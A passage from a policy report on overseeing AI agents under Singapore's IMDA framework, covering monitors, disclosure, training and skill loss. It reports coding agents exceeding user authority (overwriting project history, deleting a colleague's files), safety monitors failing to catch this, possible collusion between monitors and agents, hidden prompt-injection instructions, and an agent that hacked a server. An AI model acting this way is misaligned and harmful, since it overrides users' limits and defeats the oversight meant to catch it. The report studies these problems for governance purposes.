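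Real cases may be harder than artificial ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of its classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of the agent overstepping. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

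The strongest evidence against relying on such monitors also concerns consent. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic checkers in three products on routine jobs. In one job, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the checker approved the agent's proposal to delete a colleague's files. In the first run, the checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority.

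Of these 143 actions, 132 broke limits that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of the agent's tools. The researchers then added the limits to the requests and submitted the same actions again, with these results:

| Checker | Unauthorised actions approved: original request | Unauthorised actions approved: limits stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | Authorised actions blocked: limits stated |
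|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a stronger model as the checker did not reliably help. Stating the limits also helped the agents, which proposed no unauthorised actions when they repeated 384 whole tasks. But the samples were small, with 24 unauthorised actions for Claude Code. The researchers also took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, and an ordinary user would probably state them less completely.

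These results are compatible with the 89% catch rate of Anthropic's classifier because the commands in that experiment were clearly dangerous, whereas deleting a file is wrong only if it belongs to someone else. A person who asked for the clean-up would know whose files they meant and could catch the mistake if they looked. Yang and colleagues did not test whether people do look, and the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment often approved actions that broke instructions shown on their screens.

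*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that humans should supervise agents more closely while the agents work, because testing cannot cover every sequence of actions and checking only the finished output misses errors. This is a good reason to check actions as they happen, but software can do some of the checking. A more serious problem, raised in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, is that AI monitors may share the blind spots of the agents they watch, or even collude with them.

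On balance, the evidence supports letting monitors replace human approval of routine, reversible actions, provided the deployer has stated the agent's limits. A human approver adds very little by the 50th harmless command. The evidence does not support removing people from high-stakes decisions, and Anthropic does not recommend it either.

The retailer could therefore let a monitor check small refunds against written limits, such as paying only the original card and never more than the purchase price, while the supervisor continues to review large ones. To test both checks together, the retailer should plant some errors before the monitor's check as well as in the supervisor's queue, then count how many get past both. This is close to the end-to-end measure that *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes.

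### Comparison with Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight, also names automation bias (the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text). Providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" that they may tend to rely on it too much.

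Unlike Singapore's framework, Article 14 will be legally binding, but it covers only high-risk systems. A recruitment agent like X0PA's would probably count as high-risk if a company used it in the EU, but the retailer's refund agent probably would not. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

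Article 14 sets no measure of how well overseers perform. IMDA's advice is more practical here, since override rates and response times at least give a deployer something to investigate. Regulators could cite the word "effectively" in Article 14 to ask for evidence such as catch rates, although the article doesn't mention them.

The article does not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

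## What deployers should tell users

The retailer's supervisor sees only large refunds, and a monitor on the payment system covers only payments. If the agent wrongly refuses a S$60 claim, no payment is made, so neither check catches the mistake. Only the customer has a reason to object, and they need to know that an agent made the decision and who can change it.

Under the framework's fourth dimension, "Enable end-user responsibility", IMDA advises deployers to give users enough information to trust agents and use them responsibly. It writes that human accountability "also extends to these users".

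### Two kinds of end user

According to IMDA, end users who deal with an agent that acts for an organisation mainly need information. These users are mostly outsiders, such as a shop's customers, but they also include employees, such as someone who asks a human resources agent about leave. End users who oversee an agent, or who work with one that acts for them, such as a coding assistant, need the same information and also training.

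The retailer's customers are therefore in the first group and its supervisor is in the second. But the supervisor is in the first group when asking the human resources agent about leave, so a deployer should decide what to tell people based on what they are doing rather than whether they are employees.

Some people affected by an agent are in neither group. Arun received Mei's S$150 without contacting the refund agent, and a job applicant may not know that an agent ranked the applications. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) lists such people separately as third parties, but the framework's advice on disclosure covers only users. The retailer could help people like Arun by stating on every refund which order it is for and whom to contact if it looks wrong.

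### The five items and a sample notice

IMDA suggests that deployers tell users about five things:

- *The user's responsibilities*, such as checking what the agent tells them. Where appropriate, users should also be able to set their own approval limits.
- *The interaction.* The interface should declare upfront that the user is dealing with an agent. A statement in separate documentation is not enough.
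- *The agent's range of actions and decisions*, meaning what the deployer has authorised it to do and decide.
- *Data.* Users should know how the agent collects, stores and uses their data, and the deployer should obtain explicit consent where necessary.
- *Human accountability and escalation.* Users need a human contact who is responsible for the agent, both for malfunctions and for decisions they disagree with.

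The retailer could cover all five in a notice that appears when a customer opens the refund chat:

> You are dealing with an AI agent. It can look up your order, approve or refuse a refund, and pay the money to the card you used. Our staff approve larger refunds. The agent cannot change your account details. Before you confirm, please check that the item and the amount are correct. The agent uses your messages and order history to decide your claim. You can read on our privacy page how long we keep them. If something goes wrong or you disagree with the decision, you can call our refunds team on the number below. They can change the decision.

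The notice leaves out the S$200 threshold. A customer might like to know it, but a fraudster could use it to avoid review by making a series of S$190 claims. Without giving the figure, the retailer can explain that people approve larger refunds and tell each customer whether a person reviewed their claim.

Asking Mei to check the item might have prevented her problem. She had typed Arun's order number, and if Arun had bought a toaster, she would have seen that the refund was not for her kettle. The screen should show the product but not Arun's name, because showing his name would reveal his data to a stranger.

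The retailer also has newer guidance on data to follow. In July, Thirunagaran (2026) reported in *Singapore introduces generative AI guidelines on use of personal data, chatbots* that the guidelines set clearer boundaries on what personal information AI models can use and how organisations should tell users about it.

A customer who reads about the refunds team at the start of a chat may have forgotten it by the time the agent refuses a claim. The refusal should therefore repeat the team's contact details and give the reason and the rule the agent applied. Without the reason, the customer cannot tell a mistake from a correct but unwelcome decision.

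### Workday's notices and factsheets

Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, gives the framework's main example of disclosure. It uses its own agents internally. One helps to screen job candidates, and another schedules interviews. IMDA's case study describes three measures:

- A notice in the interface, for example in Slack or Microsoft Teams, tells users that the tool runs on AI and supports a limited range of actions. It appears whenever a user interacts with the agent.
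- Factsheets list what each agent can do, such as comparing candidates with a job's requirements or reminding interviewers of appointments. They also list what it cannot do, such as making decisions on hiring or promotion, or initiating changes to workers' records.
- In sensitive work such as screening, each recommendation comes with an explanation of the data considered, the main factors and any uncertainties.

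The list of things an agent cannot do is a useful addition to IMDA's five items because it helps users recognise faults. An employee who has read that the agent cannot initiate changes to records will know to report a record that changes after a chat. But "cannot" should describe a limit that software enforces. If the agent has access to the records and only a written instruction not to change them, the company cannot guarantee what the factsheet says.

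The statement that an agent "cannot make hiring decisions" also needs care because, as at X0PA, the agent's ranking can determine which profiles a recruiter reads. The agent's explanations could help the recruiter question a ranking, but they may leave out what influenced it.

The case study does not mention any notice to job candidates, who have the most to lose from a poor ranking. It also gives no figures on how many employees read the factsheets or challenge a recommendation.

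### Whether people read and act on disclosures

Evidence on how people respond to notices from AI agents is scarce, but research on similar notices suggests that people ignore long documents. In one experiment, the communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed clauses in the terms of service, including one that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. This supports IMDA's advice to put the declaration in the interface.

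People react to a short statement that they are dealing with a machine, though not always in a way that helps them. In a field experiment published by Xueming Luo and colleagues in 2019, a financial company offered loans by phone to more than 6,200 customers. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as well as proficient staff, but purchases fell by almost 80% when it disclosed at the start of the call that it was a chatbot. In 13 experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI.

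Customers have become much more used to AI since 2019, so the effect on sales may now be smaller. But these results show why a company might prefer to keep the declaration in its documentation. They do not show that disclosure helps people catch an agent's mistakes, which IMDA would need if it wants informed users to act as a safeguard.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that the agent is AI. The makers of enterprise platforms, which businesses use to build their own agents, generally leave it to those businesses to tell their customers.

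The retailer therefore has to write its own notice, and may struggle to find the information for it. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 69 of 104 safety and evaluation entries (66%) for enterprise agents. A vendor may tell its customers more than it publishes, so the retailer should ask the vendor before promising the public anything about the agent.

Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, and an agent may disclose that it is AI even if its documentation doesn't mention this. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Some products will also have changed since the end of 2025.

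Their index points to another difficulty in describing what an agent can do. In ChatGPT Agent, a user can ask a harmless question and then, in the same window, make a request that leads the agent to act on a website. Users may not anticipate which requests have real consequences. The interface also needs to warn them when the agent switches from answering to acting, because a general notice at the start cannot solve this problem.

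### Can information make users responsible?

IMDA's example of a user's responsibility is to double-check "all information provided by the agent". This is sensible advice for chatbot users. *Safe & Secure Use of Generative AI for Individuals*, by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore and IMDA, tells people to compare a chatbot's answers with official sources before using or sharing them. With an agent, there may be no time to check. The Straits Times' *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026) notes that an agent may disclose sensitive information before users realise anything is wrong.

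The advice fits the retailer's customers even less well. The retailer is the official source on its own refunds, and its agent is speaking for it. Customers can check their own order and the amount, but they cannot see the courier's record or the agent's instructions.

A notice telling customers to double-check everything would also place a large burden on them. If the 900 customers whose claims the agent settles alone each spent three minutes checking, they would spend 45 hours a day looking for about nine wrong decisions. The retailer's own staff, who would have the records, could check the same claims in 30 hours, at two minutes each. The retailer gave the work to an agent because 30 hours of staff time was too expensive, and the notice would shift that work to customers.

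The Canadian tribunal in the Air Canada case rejected a similar demand. The chatbot's wrong answer contained a link to a page with the correct rule, and the airline argued that Moffatt could have found it there. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

Lawyers in IMDA's working group on legal responsibility worried that every company in the supply chain would disclaim responsibility by stating that agents can behave unexpectedly, leaving end users to bear the burden. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act and Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act limit some disclaimers. The group did not settle how far disclaimers should go, but said that in the meantime disclaimers should describe an agent's abilities and limits in language end users can understand. Developers should also not overstate an agent's reliability and then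 rely on a sweeping disclaimer.

Disclaimers do not always prevent liability. HHQ's *Managing Liability in Agentic AI Deployment*, a law firm's article, reports that Google was held liable for inaccurate AI search summaries despite its warning about their accuracy.

A defender of IMDA's approach can reply that disclosure also gives users power over the deployer. If customers know that an agent refused their claim, which rule it applied and whom to call, they can demand an explanation and a correction. The retailer would also learn about wrong refusals from complaints. If 40 customers call about the same kind of refusal in a week, the product team learns of a fault that no supervisor noticed.

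This is a good reply, but its value depends almost entirely on the human contact. The customer gains nothing if the refunds team can only read back the agent's decision. The team needs access to the records, authority to reverse a decision and enough staff to answer. The retailer should track how long callers wait and how often the team changes a decision, although a low rate of changes would be as ambiguous as a low override rate.

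IMDA's list provides a person for when something has gone wrong. Josephine Teo went a little further than the framework at the panel discussion in January, saying people should still be able to deal with a human if they wish, according to The Star. Her remark implies a choice from the start, which would matter most to customers who find it hard to explain an unusual problem to an agent or to recognise when the agent has made a mistake.

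Informing users can therefore make them responsible for things they know and control, such as giving the right order number or not sharing a password, but not for the agent's judgement. If the retailer asks customers to check the amount and they confirm a wrong one, it can fairly say that they share responsibility for the mistake. If the agent misreads the returns policy, the notice does not change who must correct the mistake.

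### The November advisory on personal agents

The framework is written for agents that an organisation deploys, but a growing number of people use personal agents that connect directly to their email, calendar and shopping accounts. Meta announced on 27 October that its agent Muse was available in Singapore. On 6 November, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (2026) issued an advisory with GovTech and IMDA on personal agents.

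The advisory tells people not to treat agents "like human assistants" by giving them the same broad access and trust, as Lee (2026), in *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy*, reports. It sets out five steps:

- *Limit access.* Users should connect only the accounts an agent needs, starting with less sensitive ones, and avoid connecting banking, government and healthcare accounts. They should not share passwords or one-time passwords. An agent that can read an inbox may also be able to read the one-time passwords that arrive there, so users could have those sent to a separate address.
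- *Keep control of important actions.* The agent should ask before it sends messages, deletes or shares files, or posts publicly. Users should prefer one-time approval to "always allow", and read-only access where possible.
- *Understand how the provider uses information.* Users should check what it collects, how long it keeps the data and whether it trains models on them. They should also delete stored memories they do not want the agent to keep.
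- *Guard against scams.* Criminals can hide instructions in websites, emails or calendar invitations, so users should watch agents as they browse and restrict who can instruct them.
- *Consider other people.* An agent that reads a user's email also reads what friends and colleagues wrote. AsiaOne adds that users should indicate when an agent has prepared or sent a message, and should not tell it to get around paywalls or login requirements.

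The advisory tells users to limit an agent through its settings and those of the services it connects to, rather than rely on chat instructions alone, which is in line with IMDA's preference for system-level controls. If something goes wrong, users should stop the agent, disconnect the affected accounts and save the activity records before deleting anything suspicious.

Lee quotes the advisory as telling users that they remain responsible for how they use agents, "including the actions these agents take on your behalf", and that they may also be liable, depending on the circumstances and applicable laws. An advisory cannot create liability, so this is a warning about existing law. It does not say when a court would hold a private user liable.

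Users can follow the advice only if their product allows it. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use's agent gave users no way to take part once a task had started. Only ten of the 30 agents in the index provided detailed action records with visible reasoning. The advisory's annex uses Muse to show where such settings are, but EconoTimes notes that the agencies neither endorse the product nor assess its security.

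### When no organisation stands between user and agent

A private user has to do much of what the framework asks of a whole company.

| | Customer dealing with a shop's agent | Employee using a work agent | Private user of a personal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who limits the agent's access | The shop | The employer | The user, within the provider's settings |
| Who approves significant actions | The shop's staff | The employee or a supervisor | The user |
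| Who looks for faults | The shop, helped by complaints | The employer, helped by the employee's reports | The user, and the provider for its own product |
| Who first answers to an outsider the agent harms | The shop | The employer | The user |

With open-source software, users may have even more to do. In its case study on OpenClaw, IMDA says users should "be prepared to implement appropriate guardrails themselves", which few people outside the software industry can do well.

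The argument for holding deployers accountable applies only partly to private users. Like companies, they choose to use the agent and benefit from it. But they can limit it only through the settings the provider offers, and they have no security team to judge the residual risk they accept. The provider designed the agent, can see faults across all its users and can correct them. It is therefore reasonable to hold users responsible for the access they gave and the actions they approved, and the provider responsible for how the product behaves within those limits.

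The midnight booking example shows how little a careful user may be able to do. Even if the woman had kept the agent away from her bank account and required approval for every message, it could still have hacked the server, because no setting in her own accounts protects someone else's computer. The advisory tells users to watch agents while they browse, but if she had to stay up until midnight to watch, she would have gained little by delegating the booking.

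IMDA's working group recognised that consumers may end up accepting most of the risk because they have little bargaining power. It suggested further study of simpler ways to resolve disputes, legal presumptions that would make fault easier to prove, and special liability rules for particular sectors. The group also discussed strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault. This could spare users and third parties a costly dispute over which company was to blame, but it might also expose companies to liability without clear limits and lead others to take less care because someone else would pay.

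The retailer's notice may also fail to reach customers who use personal agents. Suppose Mei tells her own agent to claim the refund. The notice appears at the point of interaction, as IMDA advises, but only her agent reads it. The retailer may not know this, since Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. The retailer should therefore email every decision to the address on the customer's account, with the reason and the refunds team's number, and ask Mei's agent to get her confirmation before accepting store credit instead of money.

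## What deployers should teach users

IMDA recommends training for employees who work with agents or oversee them, because a notice is not enough to prepare them. A notice can list a contact for customers who receive a wrong refund, but the retailer's supervisor needs training to recognise the error. The training should help employees supervise an agent well and preserve the skills they would need to work without an agent.

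### The training IMDA recommends

IMDA's advice covers five topics:

- *When to use an agent.* Staff should know which tasks suit the agent and which do not. For example, a company may forbid its use with confidential data.
- *How to instruct it.* A clerk who writes "sort out these returns" leaves the agent to decide whether that includes paying them. "List the returns with no courier record and change nothing" is much clearer.
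- *What it can do.* Staff who know an agent's range of actions can judge how much damage a mistake might cause.
- *How it commonly fails.* An agent may hallucinate, or get stuck in a loop after an error.
- *How to report a wrong action.* Reports from staff who override the agent can help the product team correct it.

IMDA also recommends refresher courses on new features and common mistakes. Employees who approve actions should learn to notice inconsistent reasoning and references to outdated policies. They also need to know the subject, because a supervisor who doesn't know the current returns policy can't tell that the agent has applied last year's.

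X0PA, the recruitment software company, trains its users on errors specific to hiring. Its agents may misread an unusual career path or give a less reliable assessment of a candidate with little recorded history. Its interview agents may miss a candidate's communication style or the finer points of a profession. Suppose a nurse spent six years caring for a parent and then retrained as a data analyst. An agent might treat those years as missing experience, so a trained recruiter would know to read that profile closely.

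Training recruiters on specific failures is more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes, because they learn where to look. But the training covers only failures X0PA already knows about, and a new model may fail differently. X0PA gives no figures on whether trained recruiters catch more errors.

### Ant International's plain-language procedures

The payments company Ant International is trialling its High-Order Program (HOP) framework, in which employees review a procedure before an agent follows it. A user describes a goal, and an agent builder helps write a specification that lists each step and the limits on the agent. The specification is in ordinary text, so compliance officers and product managers can also read and edit it. The builder turns the specification into code only after the user confirms it.

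Ant's example is searching for reverse shell attacks, in which malicious code makes a victim's computer connect out to the attacker. Such a connection can look normal, so a security analyst may have no set procedure for finding it. The analyst can begin by asking whether any outgoing connections look suspicious. The builder then proposes a procedure that examines file names, file locations and destination addresses, and the analyst revises it with the builder before confirming it. The builder also gives confidence scores for the workflows it proposes.

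The finished workflow checks its own results. It may reconstruct the original task from the output, compare the answer with other language models' answers, or test whether the format is right. If a check fails, the workflow notifies the user that it is retrying, and it stops after a set number of failures.

With this method, people judge the plan rather than each action. The retailer's supervisor could study a rule such as "pay the refund if the courier confirms the return" once, instead of judging 100 refunds a day. Reading one page carefully is easier than staying alert through 100 similar requests, which may be one reason Claude Code's users reject plans more often than single actions.

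However, a mistake in a plan does more damage because the agent repeats it. The retailer's rule would refund customers who send back empty boxes, and Ant's checks might find nothing wrong because each refund follows the procedure. The code can also differ from the text. If the builder codes "confirms the return" as "has any record of the parcel", the agent follows a different rule from the one the supervisor approved. The retailer should test the finished workflow on old claims whose correct outcomes it knows, including some empty boxes, before letting it pay anyone.

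People miss errors in plans as well. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways of making people think harder before they accept an AI system's plan and draft for a writing task. Participants were generally less accurate on the three tasks with planted errors than on the two without. Users who review a plan instead of every action make fewer decisions, but they need to understand the work just as well.

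### Does training reduce over-trust?

Altered recommendations misled doctors in the Pakistan trial even though all of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Doctors who received the altered recommendations ranked the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those who received the unaltered ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial had no untrained group. The course may still have helped, since untrained doctors might have done much worse, but they might also have done just as well.

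*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) compared 141 people who played the part of a language model going through training with 133 who did a different activity. The role-players reported higher AI literacy afterwards, averaging 55.2 compared with 51.4. But trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 among the role-players and from 4.91 to 4.54 among the others. The researchers suggest this may be because both activities discussed AI's limitations.

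A deployer needs training that helps people tell valid refunds from wrong ones, which is not quite the same as lowering their trust. Neither a literacy score nor a trust score measures this ability.

Knowing the subject seems to help people a little in catching the AI's mistakes. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online as they made decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online recruits 75.5%. When the AI explained its reasoning but did not highlight the relevant text, the two groups did not differ significantly. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw no AI suggestions made fewer errors than people who saw them.

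There is less evidence on how long the effects of training last. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with AI corrected people's beliefs about particular claims but built no lasting skill at judging new ones. Training that only explains why last week's refunds were wrong could likewise fail to teach users how to judge new refunds.

Feedback on people's own mistakes looks more promising. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed many more hidden defects after seeing how their first solutions had performed, and airport screeners' scores rose over years of immediate feedback. Familiarity with the tasks or images may partly explain both improvements.

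A large deployer could test whether its training works. It could train a randomly chosen half of its reviewers, plant errors in both groups' queues, compare how many each group catches, and repeat the test three months later. To distinguish a catch rate of 70% from one of 50%, it would need roughly 90 planted errors in each group, and more if individual reviewers differ widely. Without such a test, a deployer has no good reason to give trained reviewers longer queues, and it should not blame a reviewer for missing an error merely because the reviewer took a course on hallucinations.

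### The tradecraft argument

Training in how agents fail is of limited use to someone who does not understand the underlying work. IMDA worries that people may lose this understanding, which it calls *tradecraft*: the basic working skill needed to do or judge a task without the agent. The argument has four steps:

1. Agents take over entry-level tasks.
2. New staff normally learn a job by doing those tasks, so they no longer learn it properly. Experienced staff get out of practice.
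3. Eventually, few people in the company can do the work without the agent.
4. If the agent malfunctions or becomes unavailable, critical work stops.

IMDA presents the last step as a risk to business continuity. The loss of expertise also threatens approval, because IMDA wants approvers to have that expertise.

Suppose the retailer's current supervisor handled refunds for five years before the agent was introduced. The supervisor learned from that work that genuine courier confirmations include the time of the scan, and is suspicious of any that don't. A successor who has only approved the agent's recommendations may never have learned this.

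If one in 100 large refunds is wrong and the catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, the retailer pays three wrong refunds every five days instead of one. The override rate also falls, from 0.8% to 0.4%, assuming neither supervisor rejects valid refunds, so a manager could easily conclude that the agent has improved.

Judging work takes less skill than doing it when the fault is visible in the result. A diner can tell that a soup is too salty without being able to cook. But the wrong television refund looked like any other. To find the fault, a supervisor has to know how couriers record returns and what a false record might look like.

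A better objection is that agents may improve faster than people lose their skills. If the agent's error rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, the retailer would pay one wrong large refund every ten days even if its supervisor caught no errors, fewer than the experienced supervisor misses now. Tradecraft would then matter less for checking routine refunds, but the retailer would still need people who can settle disputes, test a new version of the agent and keep the shop running without it.

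IMDA cites *Generative AI at Work*, an article in The Quarterly Journal of Economics, as an example of research on skill loss. But IMDA's argument combines claims about how newcomers learn, how experts forget and what happens when an agent fails, and these need different kinds of evidence.

### How AI affects learning

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested the claim about newcomers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment published by Anthropic. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used the programming language Python at least once a week but did not know Trio, a library of ready-made Python code. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. About half could use an AI assistant that would write the code if asked, and the rest worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

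The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors.

The quiz focused on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which are the skills an engineer needs to check an agent's work. The engineers who had help were worse at those too, which is relevant to the objection that judging work takes less skill than doing it.

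How they used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal, as the averages below show.

| How participants used the AI | Participants | Time on task | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
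| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better programmers or keener to learn. Shen and Tamkin also tested people only minutes after the task, so low scores do not prove that the engineers would still lack the skill after a year in the job. Most of the engineers used the assistant for only part of the work, and the four who delegated everything most resemble people who work with an agent.

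Other evidence is mixed. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. People also did better with AI than later alone, so a manager who sees only assisted work will overestimate what an employee can do without the agent.

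*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. A practice pattern that suggests AI use was associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those linked to teams for two elite programming contests. The researchers think that contests that ban AI select people who use it to practise more effectively rather than to avoid practice. The study cannot prove this because it did not assign users to different ways of practising. It does suggest testing employees without AI, since people with very different skills can produce the same work when AI helps them.

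AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that, among only six doctors, those who trained with AI later performed better on their own than those trained conventionally. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that in controlled experiments, people repeatedly perform better with AI but show flat or reduced ability afterwards, and that much depends on how they interact with it. It does not present this as proof that AI is eroding learning at scale, because the data companies collect on AI use do not show what people have learned.

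### Whether experts lose their skills

The best-known evidence on experienced staff comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews Budzyń and colleagues' study of four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 performed without AI in the three months after.

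The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted procedures before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to AI exposure, so something else may have changed between the periods. Zhou notes that the patients differed and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which can affect how much they find. The later group included more men, in whom the doctors found adenomas more often, so that difference should have raised detection and cannot explain the fall. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before.

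A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
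| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had AI was statistically significant. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors, this group performed almost the same after losing access to AI as before getting it. Three of these doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

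Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once people have to work without AI again.

That would be good news for doctors but less so for business continuity. An outage may last only a day, and employees would face it straight after months of working with the agent, before they had time to recover, so the Polish study is probably the closer comparison. Neither study tests IMDA's main worry, because all these doctors still performed every procedure themselves, whereas a refund clerk whose work an agent has taken over gets no practice.

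Even skilled staff may also be too few to cover for an agent during an outage. If a clerk needs six minutes to settle a refund claim from scratch, four capable employees working eight hours each could settle only 320 of the retailer's 1,000 daily claims. The retailer should decide in advance which claims can wait. A company whose agent runs the payroll can postpone less of the work, and may need an outside provider on call or a simpler program that can repeat last month's payments.

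### What practice would cost, and who would pay

IMDA recommends identifying the core capabilities of each job and giving employees enough training and "work exposure" to maintain those capabilities. For the retailer's refund team, these might include applying the returns policy, reading a courier's record, spotting a forged receipt and paying a refund by hand. IMDA does not estimate the cost or say who should bear it.

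The cost to the retailer could be small. Suppose four employees each settle 20 randomly chosen claims a week without seeing the agent's recommendation. At six minutes a claim and S$30 an hour, this costs S$240. If the supervisor spends another two hours discussing the difficult ones, the total is S$300 a week, or S$15,600 a year. That is 2% of what it would cost to settle all 5,000 weekly claims by hand. Few claims are fraudulent, so the supervisor should add some old fraudulent ones.

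Besides practice, the retailer would get an independent check on the agent, because the agent's recommendations cannot have influenced the employees' 80 decisions a week. The sample would also include small claims that the agent wrongly refused, which never reach the supervisor's queue.

Practice takes more time in jobs that take years to learn. A trainee lawyer or engineer may need weeks to do what an agent does in an hour, and a senior colleague has to correct the result. Shen and Tamkin's table suggests a quicker approach, in which trainees use AI but must ask about its work until they can explain it. The evidence comes from a handful of people, so an employer that tries this should regularly test trainees without AI.

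Keeping entry-level jobs is harder. If the agent replaces ten refund clerks, the retailer saves ten salaries but no longer has anyone to promote when the supervisor leaves. It could keep one or two clerks mainly to train them, or hire an experienced supervisor from another shop. Hiring is cheaper for each shop, but it stops working if every shop does it, because nobody is training the next supervisors.

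The deployer should pay for the skills that its checkpoints and outage plans require, since it keeps the savings from the agent. In practice, it may instead expect employees to practise in their own time, or to practise during work and meet the same targets in the hours left. If it provides no practice, customers face more missed errors and longer outages.

The case for public money is stronger where employees can take their skills to another employer. A company that pays to train a junior engineer may lose that engineer to a competitor that paid nothing, so without subsidies companies will probably train too few engineers. Singapore already subsidises courses through its SkillsFuture programme. Employees can learn consumer law or the basics of programming from a course, but they would still need paid time to practise on their own company's work.
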